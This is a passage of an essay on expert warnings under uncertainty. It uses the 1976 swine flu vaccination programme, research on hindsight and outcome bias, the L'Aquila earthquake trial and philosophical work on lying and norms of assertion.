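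Mathews had also treated whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918 as a single question. Most of the advisers expected it to be milder. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if an adviser gave a 2% chance to the virus spreading and a 2% chance to a 1918-like death rate, the chance of both would be tiny. It would be 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, if the second 2% assumes that the virus spreads.

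The epidemic's failure to appear therefore counts much more against some people than others. Someone undecided between an adviser who said 20% and one who said 2% should now give the first a 45% chance of being right, down from 50%. If Kilbourne's "very likely" meant 90%, someone undecided between him and a colleague who said 10% should now give Kilbourne only a 10% chance. Mathews's "will" was false, and it was also unjustified when he wrote it, because the evidence didn't support anything close to certainty.

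In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended his "unyielding position" in favour of immediate vaccination as the best that science could offer in an unprecedented situation. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that the experts' conclusions were consistent with the evidence, but object that "the paucity of evidence belied the force with which conclusions were advanced". That seems a fair criticism of the memorandum, but it doesn't apply to the advisers' private estimates, which were modest and which the president never heard.

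### Was the risk above the threshold?

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) did the calculation that the government had not done. They surveyed experts anonymously, used a 10% probability of an epidemic, and estimated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion without precautions. They assumed that buying and giving the vaccine would cost $1 per person in the target population.

A programme for all 213 million Americans would cost $213 million on those figures, or about 3.5% of $6 billion. If it prevented all the losses, it would be worth its cost at any probability above roughly 3.5%. If it prevented only a third of them, because many people refused the vaccine or it failed to protect them, the threshold would rise to nearly 11%. The advisers' private range of 2% to 20% includes both thresholds, so the case for vaccinating everyone was close even among people who took the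 threat seriously.

Schoenbaum and his colleagues concluded that offering the vaccine to everybody would not bring the greatest net benefit. They judged a programme for adults aged 25 and over economically justifiable if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The article appeared on 30 September, one day before vaccinations began. A month earlier, a Gallup poll had found that 53% of Americans intended to get vaccinated.

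About 40 million people were vaccinated, which was under a third of the country's adults but twice as many as had ever received a flu vaccine in one season. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is occasionally fatal. A doctor in Minnesota reported a case in late November, others followed, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme. By then, according to Hansen and Tickner, the CDC had heard of 107 cases and six deaths.

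The CDC's surveillance data soon suggested that vaccination had multiplied the risk of the syndrome by eleven. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000 per person vaccinated, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, vaccinating the whole country would have led to some 2,000 cases and 100 deaths. The relatively mild pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans. A 10% chance of another like it amounts to 3,300 expected deaths, so even if officials had known about the side effect in March, it would not have been a strong reason against vaccinating.

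By December, however, nine months had passed without another outbreak anywhere. The vaccine now had almost nothing to prevent, so even a small risk outweighed its benefits. One can therefore consistently defend both starting the programme and ending it. Sencer and Millar similarly write that the benefits would have eclipsed the small apparent risk if the virus had been spreading.

Sencer and Millar also argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The threshold supports this when the harm is much larger than the cost of the precaution, because most mistakes should then be false alarms. But officials still have to consider how likely an epidemic is, so the argument doesn't justify every precaution against every possible one. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

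### The chances to reconsider

In March the government had to decide quickly whether to order vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for months. The government had more time to decide whether to use the vaccine, because nobody could be vaccinated before the summer. In his memorandum, Sencer treated the two decisions as one and told the government to "go or no go".

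Injecting the vaccine needed a higher probability of an epidemic to justify it than ordering it did. Ordering it cost money but kept the option of using it. Injecting 200 million people cost more and exposed them to side effects that nobody could yet measure. Russell Alexander, a public health professor among the advisers, saw this at the March meeting and asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered him.

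Sencer had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. By the time doctors found a second outbreak, it might be too late to start vaccinating. His staff thought that air travellers could carry the virus across the country in less than two months, while vaccinating everyone would take two or three, and immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection. Some state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done the job in six weeks or two months, but their claim was never tested. If Sencer was right about the speed, that was a good reason to start early, but the government could still have answered Alexander's question by agreeing on what would make it stop.

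Officials had another opportunity to reconsider in June. Trials had shown that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers, and no swine flu had appeared in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was approaching its peak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and backed the programme in March, now wanted to store the doses and train volunteers to give them quickly if the virus returned. Most of the advisers voted to go ahead.

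In July President Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was literally correct, but most specialists thought the odds were falling every week. Suppose the risk had been 10% in March, and a virus that was going to cause an epidemic had a 50% chance of appearing somewhere by July. Its absence would then reduce the risk to about 5%. If the virus had a 90% chance of appearing, the risk would fall to about 1%. An official who had written down 10% in March would have had to lower that number in July, but Cooper had only ever called the probability unknown, so he had no number to revise.

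A numerical estimate of the risk might not have changed the decision in March. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face the voters after an epidemic and explain that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. But an estimate could have given Ford a reason to reconsider in July, before he pressed Congress to take on the manufacturers' legal liability. Congress's auditors later recommended setting dates for formal reviews in advance. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought review dates would achieve little unless somebody first wrote down which evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

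### Who should set the threshold?

Sencer believed people would die if the government did too little, and his memorandum left the government little choice. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether an expert may let the consequences of a mistake affect what she asserts. They call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk."

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner wanted much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

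Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave others to decide what to do. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. In 1976, for example, a 5% chance of an epidemic might have been enough to justify ordering vaccine but too little to justify injecting healthy children with it.

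Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has made the same kind of judgement one step earlier. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a further claim about it. That seems right about a single belief, but it doesn't remove the many smaller choices that go into an estimate. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the example of a study of the pollutant dioxin, in which pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling every doubtful slide cancerous tends to overstate the danger, and calling them all harmless tends to understate it, so any estimate of the risk to humans already depends on those decisions.

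In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that experts may consider the consequences of error when deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not treat a desirable result as if it were evidence. Several of the advisers in 1976 had hopes for the programme that had nothing to do with the virus. Kilbourne wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine, and another adviser saw a chance to raise the standing of epidemiology. These hopes may have been admirable, but they were not evidence that an epidemic was coming.

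Letting the consequences of error affect a stated probability can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the engineer privately puts the risk to the dam at 1% but tells the owner 5%, to be on the safe side. The owner knows that a failure would cost fifty times as much as a repair, so he will pay for the repair if the risk is above 2%. Because he and the engineer have both allowed for the severity of a failure, he pays for a repair that wasn't worth the money at the engineer's real estimate of 1%.

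Sometimes an expert cannot report a probability. A siren is either on or off, so whoever controls it has to apply a threshold, though officials can still choose that threshold openly beforehand, as Alexander wanted. A memorandum to a president can include a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that Sencer had acted as a salesman when he should have been a technician who gives elected superiors the material for their own judgement. Sencer and Millar later endorsed a version of this division of labour. They agreed with Dowdle's *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that assessing a risk and managing it are separate functions, but added that policymakers must understand both.

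Experts can say what they think should be done while keeping that advice separate from their estimate of the risk. An engineer can tell a dam's owner that she puts the risk of failure at 5% and would repair the dam at anything above 2%. The owner can then accept her estimate but disagree about how much safety is worth.

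## How does knowing the outcome distort our judgement of those who warned?

Suppose the owner accepts the engineer's estimate of 5% and pays a million dollars for the repair. While digging, the workmen find a ledge of rock that would have saved the dam anyway. The owner now knows something the engineer could not have known, and this can distort his judgement of her in two ways. He may decide that the dam was obviously safe all along. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Or he may agree that 5% was the right figure and still think worse of the decision to repair. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result gives no further evidence of how well somebody made it.

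### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003; first published in 1975) gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and used to fighting in the mountains. The British officers suffered in the heat and cold and "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

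The war could have ended in four ways. One group of students read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a last sentence that presented a different one of these endings as true, so three groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

| Possible ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
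|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher average probability after reading that it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The ending they read also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

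These changes need not be mistakes. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that they were better soldiers than the account suggested, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can prove what the right probability was for a single war. So he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still raised its probability by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not been told an ending. Those who had been told one themselves guessed a probability for it 8.7 points higher than classmates who had not. An owner does much the same when he insists that the engineer must have seen the dam was sound.

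People also misremember their own forecasts. Early in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's coming visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

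The swine flu advisers reported their private odds of 2% to 20% only after the epidemic did not come, so they may have remembered being less worried than they were. Any error was probably not huge, because an anonymous survey published before the winter by Schoenbaum and his colleagues used 10%.

### How well the finding has held up

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study, of which one succeeded and two failed.

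In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending. Among 890 participants, the average effect was d = 0.60, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.6 standard deviations. If we randomly picked one person who knew an ending and one who did not, the person who knew it would give that ending the higher probability about two times in three, compared with one time in two if there were no bias. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment, on how people judge results still to come, with 608 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect in that replication as 0.40.

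Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and those who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was 0.12. The other failed replication in the atlas, by Pinto (2024), adds the same question about symptoms of depression and reports its result in almost the same words. The two may well describe the same data, so it would be wrong to count them as two independent failures.

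Two older meta-analyses also found hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to an effect of about 0.35. The true average may be lower, because researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish, and only 12 of the 95 studies in the 2004 analysis were unpublished. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings. It concentrates on studies he especially likes, so it is a better guide to the range of the research than to the size of the effect.

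The studies support a real but small to moderate hindsight bias that does not appear in every sample. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that it would change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Citing hindsight bias is therefore not enough to dismiss a particular critic of a failed warning, since many people in these experiments did not show it and the critic may have good reasons.

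### Good decisions that turn out badly

To study outcome bias separately, researchers have to stop people from revising the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by stating the odds. They asked 20 American undergraduates to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pains that had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

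The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. They could learn nothing about the doctor's reasoning from the result, because they already had all the information the doctor had. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, although they had taken it into account themselves, and the eighth was unsure.

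Twenty students is a very small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so many repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, put the heart case to 692 people online and showed each person only one ending. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. It was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. The newer design is closer to ordinary life, where the owner of a dam, for example, sees only one outcome.

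It is less clear whether hindsight bias causes outcome bias, that is, whether people think worse of the doctor because the patient's death now seems to have been likely. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues tested this in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* with data on several decisions, including a couple's choice to invest their life savings and a social worker's choice not to report a child's broken arm. People thought much worse of decisions that turned out badly, but changes in how likely the outcome seemed explained little or none of the difference. The researchers cite similar results from a study of the decision to host the London Olympics.

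Studies of blame suggest the opposite. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people. When an action had led to harm, participants thought the harm had been more probable, and therefore judged the person more negligent and more to blame. The results may differ because the researchers asked different questions. Negligence depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was, so people judging it have to think about the odds. They can call a decision bad without doing so, and in Baron and Hershey's cases the odds were fixed anyway.

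### When the harm never comes

Most of this research concerns harms that happened. When a study includes a harmless ending, it is usually for comparison. For example, in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same case with a suicide, a homicide or no incident at the end. Their aim was to improve investigations of disasters. Few studies examine how people judge someone who raised a false alarm, so most of the evidence is indirect.

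After Nixon's trips, people remembered giving lower odds to events that did not occur than they had actually given. Students who read an account of the Gurkha war without its ending gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 14.3%. An adviser who had warned London of a 20% chance of defeat would have seemed about right to the first group and rather alarmist to the second. Across all the accounts, students who had read an ending were also more likely to say that one of the other endings had been impossible.

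Baron and Hershey came closest to testing outcome bias after a false alarm. In another of their experiments, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it an average of 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Across four such pairs of cases, they rated the cautious choice about 5 points lower when the riskier one would have turned out better. The man resembles an owner who pays for a repair and then finds the ledge of rock. But nobody had warned him of anything, and he had only a few hundred dollars at stake, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

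Hindsight bias should be mild when a warning gave a low probability. Fischhoff found that an ending changed people's estimates less if it had seemed likely beforehand, and an engineer who says 5% expects the dam to stand. On average, reading an ending in his first experiment roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the news that the dam was sound had the same effect, the owner would come to think the risk had been about 2.6%, which is still above the 2% threshold for repairing it. Outcome bias is probably the greater danger for this engineer, because the owner may accept her figure and still resent the bill.

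Roese and Vohs (2012), in another article called *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three beliefs that people often mix up: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". An owner who has paid for a needless repair can claim all three about his sound dam, but each claim needs different evidence. Old letters would show whether he said at the time that the dam would stand. The ledge supports the claim that the dam had to stand, but it supports his claim to have known only if he knew about the ledge before the work began.

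### The L'Aquila trial

In the best-known trial of experts after a disaster, the experts were tried for reassuring the public. Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a retired technician had been predicting a large earthquake, when an official commission met there on 31 March 2009. According to *Distributing epistemic and practical risks*, a comparative study of how scientists communicate about earthquakes, the experts correctly told the public that there was no evidence that such tremors could predict an earthquake. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and engineers and one government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

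Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, a review of research on hindsight bias, use the conviction as an example of the bias. They think the court decided that the seven should have known more than they did. But they describe the offence as a failure to warn of the earthquake, which is not quite what the court had to decide. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reports that prosecutors argued that reassuring statements by the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake. Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016) reports that the judge found the experts had assessed the risk superficially. An assessment can be superficial whether or not an earthquake follows, so the judge was at least asking the right kind of question.

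If the tremors had died away, the same seven people could have held the same meeting and made the same statements without being put on trial. Baron and Hershey point out more generally that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious". They upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis, because only his words had a proven link to what some of the victims did, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Italy's supreme court confirmed both results a year later. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, told Eos that it was "simplistic" to make De Bernardinis and his department solely responsible for what the public heard. Lucy Jones of the US Geological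 Survey told Physics World that the experts' analysis had been technically correct, but she did not think seismologists should treat the acquittal as vindicating their procedures.

Like the trial judge, the appeal judges knew about the 309 deaths, so knowing the outcome did not force them to convict. The courts also needed to consider the outcome to decide whether a reassurance had led to a death. Hindsight bias may have influenced the first verdict, but we can't tell from the verdict alone. Testing this would require giving the record of the meeting to other judges who did not know that an earthquake had followed.

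### When the outcome is fair evidence

The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments knew everything that the doctor knew, but people who judge a real expert seldom have all her information. They may not know what data she had or how carefully she checked it, and she may have reasons to hide her mistakes. The outcome then gives them a clue to how well she worked. Hershey and Baron (1992) used this point in *Judgment by outcomes* to criticise other researchers for showing that people judge by outcomes without showing that it is wrong to do so.

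Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their argument rests on a probabilistic version of a well-known fallacy. The ordinary fallacy is to conclude that a decision was bad because its result was bad and bad decisions lead to bad results. That conclusion doesn't follow, but a bad result is still some evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which can differ greatly between a false alarm and a miss.

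Suppose half of all engineers are careful and half are careless. The careful ones warn about dams with a 10% risk of failure and reassure owners about dams with a 0.1% risk. The careless ones hardly look, so the dams they assess have a 1% risk whether they warn or reassure. If an engineer warns and the dam stands, the chance that she is careless rises only from 50% to 52%. If she reassures the owner and the dam fails, it rises to 91%. On these figures, an owner has good reason to demand an inquiry if a dam collapses after a reassurance, but almost none if it stands after a warning. Once investigators have the engineer's notes and measurements, they can judge her work directly, and the outcome should count for much less.

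*The skewing effect of outcome evidence* describes a similar argument among legal scholars. Behavioural economists worry that knowing that harm followed leads courts to find too many people at fault, and some want to change the legal standard or demand stronger evidence. Rational choice theorists answer that a court with imperfect information about someone's conduct should take the harm into account.

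The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019). He argues that even a critic who has seen all the expert's evidence may have misread it, and that the outcome is some evidence of which way the critic erred. That is true, but after a false alarm this evidence is often very weak. After five quiet years, the owner who was torn between two engineers was entitled to lower his estimate by a fraction of a point, but not to conclude that the risk had been negligible.

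### What reduces the distortion

Asking people to ignore the outcome achieves very little. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could have been due to chance. In his 2025 review, he concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies where researchers had tried to reduce it than in other studies.

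Some of the more active methods look better. Roese and Vohs report that people show less hindsight bias when they consider other ways the same outcome could have come about. Fischhoff thinks reconstructing how things looked at the time might help. A reviewer of the swine flu programme might start with the reports that reached the CDC by March 1976 and write down what could have happened next, before looking at what did happen.

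Comparing both outcomes also helps. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, a study of moral and legal judgement, found that the outcome affected blame only about half as much when the same people judged both a lucky and an unlucky version of a case. The owner can ask what he would think of the engineer if the workmen had found no ledge. If he would have praised her for the same measurements and advice, he has no good reason to criticise her now.

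The most thorough remedy is to give the file to somebody who doesn't know the outcome, like the students who read no ending. This works for an obscure dam, but it would be hard to find an epidemiologist who hasn't heard what happened in 1976. For such a case, a reviewer might have to disguise the names and dates before handing over the file. Fischhoff achieved much the same effect by choosing a war his students did not know.

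When a forecast is written down, nobody has to rely on memory to know what the expert said. Scientists often record their predictions before an experiment partly for this reason. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who object that researchers have merely assumed that they are biased about their own predictions and need this protection. Even if the objection is right about scientists, an expert who warns the public also has critics who will misremember what she said, and a dated document can correct them.

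However, a written probability does not prevent outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues required participants to answer a question about the operation's 8% death rate correctly before they could rate the decision to operate. Those who read that the operation had failed still thought much worse of the decision.

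## When is a false warning a lie, and when is it an honest error?

Critics of a failed warning often call the expert a liar. Augustine, the bishop and theologian who died in 430, wrote that someone who says what he has in his mind does not lie, even if it is false. But he may still be at fault if he "believes what he ought not to believe" or thinks he knows something that he doesn't. The philosophers Kneer and Marsili quote this passage at the start of *The truth about assertion and retraction*, their review of experiments on how people judge what others say. By this standard, the engineer who misplaced a decimal point did not lie but may still be at fault.

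### What makes a statement a lie

No definition of lying satisfies everybody, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional one. A person lies when she tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, an engineer who invents a danger to get a repair contract has lied, even if the owner doesn't believe her.

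The definition requires a lie to be a statement, so an engineer who notices a leak and keeps quiet has not lied, though what she did may be worse. Silence can be a statement if people have agreed on its meaning, as when a prospective juror in California committed perjury by failing to raise his hand in answer to questions. The speaker also has to believe that the statement is false, so nobody lies by giving a warning she believes, however wrong it is. Finally, she has to address the person she deceives, so an engineer who tells a colleague a false story so that the owner will overhear it does not lie to the owner. Some philosophers think this last requirement makes the definition too narrow.

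Philosophers disagree more about whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. A witness may repeat a false story in court because he fears the defendant, without hoping that anyone will believe it. Many philosophers call this a lie, and Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. The dispute matters little for warnings, since people who invent a danger nearly always want others to believe in it.

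Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie must be false, as the Oxford English Dictionary's definition requires. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his Fascist guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is with his cousins, but the guards find him in the cemetery. The prisoner lied by the traditional definition, and Marsili cites several studies in which ordinary people also called insincere but true statements lies. The dispute matters for an engineer who invents a danger that turns out to be real, but it can't affect the verdict on a false alarm, because the statement is false anyway.

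These definitions are all harder to apply when the speaker is unsure. Suppose the engineer says flatly that the dam will fail. If she privately gives this a 5% chance, she is clearly lying. If she gives it a 50% chance, whether she is lying depends on how we define insincerity. Some philosophers think that a speaker lies whenever she doesn't believe what she asserts, so the engineer would be lying. Others think that she must also believe the statement is at least probably false, so she would not be. Marsili objects that any exact cut-off for "probably" would be arbitrary. If being 75% sure that a statement is false makes it a lie, he sees no reason why being 60% sure shouldn't. He suggests that a speaker is insincere when she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true, and that cases near the middle are borderline.

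### Four rules for making a claim

A person who doesn't lie may still not have been entitled to say what she did. Philosophers have proposed four rules for when someone is entitled to assert something. The table applies them to three engineers who each sincerely tell an owner that his dam will fail.

| Assert something only if... | Good evidence, but a hidden ledge of rock saves the dam | A misplaced decimal point, and the dam stands | The wrong file, but the dam happens to fail |
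|---|---|---|---|
| you know it | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| it is true | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| you believe it for good reasons | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| you believe it | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |

The engineer with good evidence could not have found out about the ledge. Yet under the knowledge rule, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, she should not have said that the dam would fail, and the truth rule leads to the same conclusion. Only the two rules that allow false statements would clear her. One of them, the belief rule, would also clear the two careless engineers, which is hard to accept when an owner is paying for their judgement.

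### The watch collector

Philosophers mostly relied on their own intuitions about these rules until John Turri began testing other people's. *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* (Graham 2023) describes an experiment that Turri published in 2013. In it, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks if she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which lists one. Half the participants read that the inventory was right, and half that it was wrong. Turri asked them whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When the inventory was wrong, over 80% said she should not, compared with 3% when it was right. Maria had the same evidence in both versions, so most participants seemed to require an assertion to be true.

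Turri, in *The Distinctive "Should" of Assertability*, found much the same with 200 more people and a seven-point scale. Their agreement that Maria should say she has the watch averaged 6.36 when she had it and 3.04 when she didn't. Whether a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor was asking made no significant difference. In another of his stories, which is closer to a warning, a father and son are camping in deer-hunting season when they hear two loud bangs, and the boy asks if they were gunshots. Agreement that the father should say they were averaged 5.82 when a hunter had fired and 2.55 when a vehicle had backfired.

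Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann suspected that the word "should" was misleading people in Turri's experiment, because it can refer either to what a rule requires or to what would help someone achieve her aim. Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, and a reader who knows that the inventory is wrong can see that she is about to fail. When Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the experiment, 89% of people said that she should not claim to have the watch. They then asked half of these people to choose between two explanations, and 64% said that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth but would not break a rule, while 35% said that she would also break a rule.

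The result reversed when researchers changed the question. Marsili and Wiegmann rewrote the story so that Maria had already answered her guest, then asked some people whether she should have said what she did and others whether she should not have. Altogether, 77.5% took Maria's side. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel asked whether Maria was permitted to say it, and nearly 77% said yes. Reuter and Brössel had also removed a sentence saying Maria knew her inventory was imperfect, because it gave her a reason for doubt. Removing it probably isn't the main explanation for the reversal, since Marsili and Wiegmann also left it out and still got Turri's result when they asked Turri's question.

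Defenders of the knowledge rule reply that people were excusing Maria for breaking it. People do sometimes excuse others this way. Turri and a colleague described a driver, Doreen, who is speeding because a mechanic's mistake has made her speedometer wrong. About half the participants denied that she was doing anything incorrect, but when participants could say she had broken a rule unintentionally, well over 90% did. Marsili and Wiegmann gave a similar choice to the 155 people who had taken Maria's side, but 139 still said she had broken no rule.

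The majority was smaller when Marsili and Wiegmann worded the choice differently. This time 76% of people called Maria's answer permissible. Of these, 74% said she had done the right thing given her evidence, while the rest said her job was to tell the truth but her mistake was excusable. So about 56% of all participants thought she had done nothing that needed an excuse.

Kneer and Marsili conclude that people expect one another to have good reasons for what they say, but do not require it to be true. They are reviewing a dispute they both took part in, but the evidence favours their side. Kneer found that people in the United States, Germany and Japan accepted false claims based on good evidence and rejected true ones based on bad evidence. Kneer and Marsili also mention the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's suggestion that Turri's results show outcome bias, which is plausible because the participants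 knew about the error in the inventory and Maria did not.

On this view, the engineer with the hidden ledge broke no rule. Kneer and Marsili think truth is the aim of making a claim, much as scoring is the aim of taking a penalty in football. A player who misses has failed but has not committed a foul. They also describe experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) in which confident speakers who were wrong but had good evidence kept their reputations, while those who were right without good evidence lost some credibility.

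However, people might expect more of an expert whose warning could lead others to spend a million dollars or leave home than they expect of Maria when she talks about her watch. Adding a federal prosecutor to Maria's story did not change people's answers in Turri's study, which is some evidence that higher stakes don't matter, but those answers were to his disputed question about what Maria "should" say.

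### Taking a warning back

Suppose the engineer says only that the dam might fail, and drilling then shows that it stands on dry, solid rock. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin tested a similar case, which Kneer and Marsili discuss. Sally, who has no way of knowing where Joe is, says he might be in Boston. George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants did not think Sally had said anything false, but they thought it would be appropriate for her to take it back. When Kneer repeated the experiment and also asked whether she was required to take it back, people generally thought she was not.

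The engineer's "might" was probably true as well, given what she knew at the time. But she has a stronger reason than Sally to withdraw it, because the owner may be about to pay for a repair and needs to know that she no longer thinks his dam is in danger. If she repeats the warning after seeing the drilling results, she is making a new statement, and it is a lie if she no longer believes it.

### Predictions and warnings

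An engineer who only predicts that a dam will fail may need less evidence than one who asserts that it will. Benton and Turri (2013), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, rank four kinds of statement by what they require of the speaker. A guess needs no evidence. A prediction needs evidence that makes the event more likely than not. An assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires knowing that one knows. People who make a stronger kind of statement also get more credit for being right.

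In *On Predicting*, Cariani agrees that a prediction can meet a lower standard, but argues that most plain statements about the future are also assertions. Someone can say "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will", but the sentence sounds wrong without "I predict that". Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket may predict that it will lose, but should not flatly state that it will if she knows only the odds.

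Cariani also relaxes the standard for predictions. A football fan can predict that Spain will win the World Cup without thinking its chances are above 50%, as long as no other team is more likely to win. In the same way, an intelligence analyst who is sure an attack is coming could predict that it will hit a particular port, even if the chance of that is only 30%, as long as every other target is less likely.

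Many warnings don't meet even this standard. The engineer who puts the risk at 10% thinks the dam will probably stand, so she shouldn't predict that it will fail. She could predict that it will stand and still advise the owner to repair it without contradicting herself. She is claiming that there is a 10% chance of failure, and she needs good evidence for that claim.

Most of the swine flu advisers were in the same position, privately putting the odds of an epidemic at 2% to 20%. Mathews, the health secretary, said there "will" be an epidemic, which odds that low would not have justified even as a prediction.

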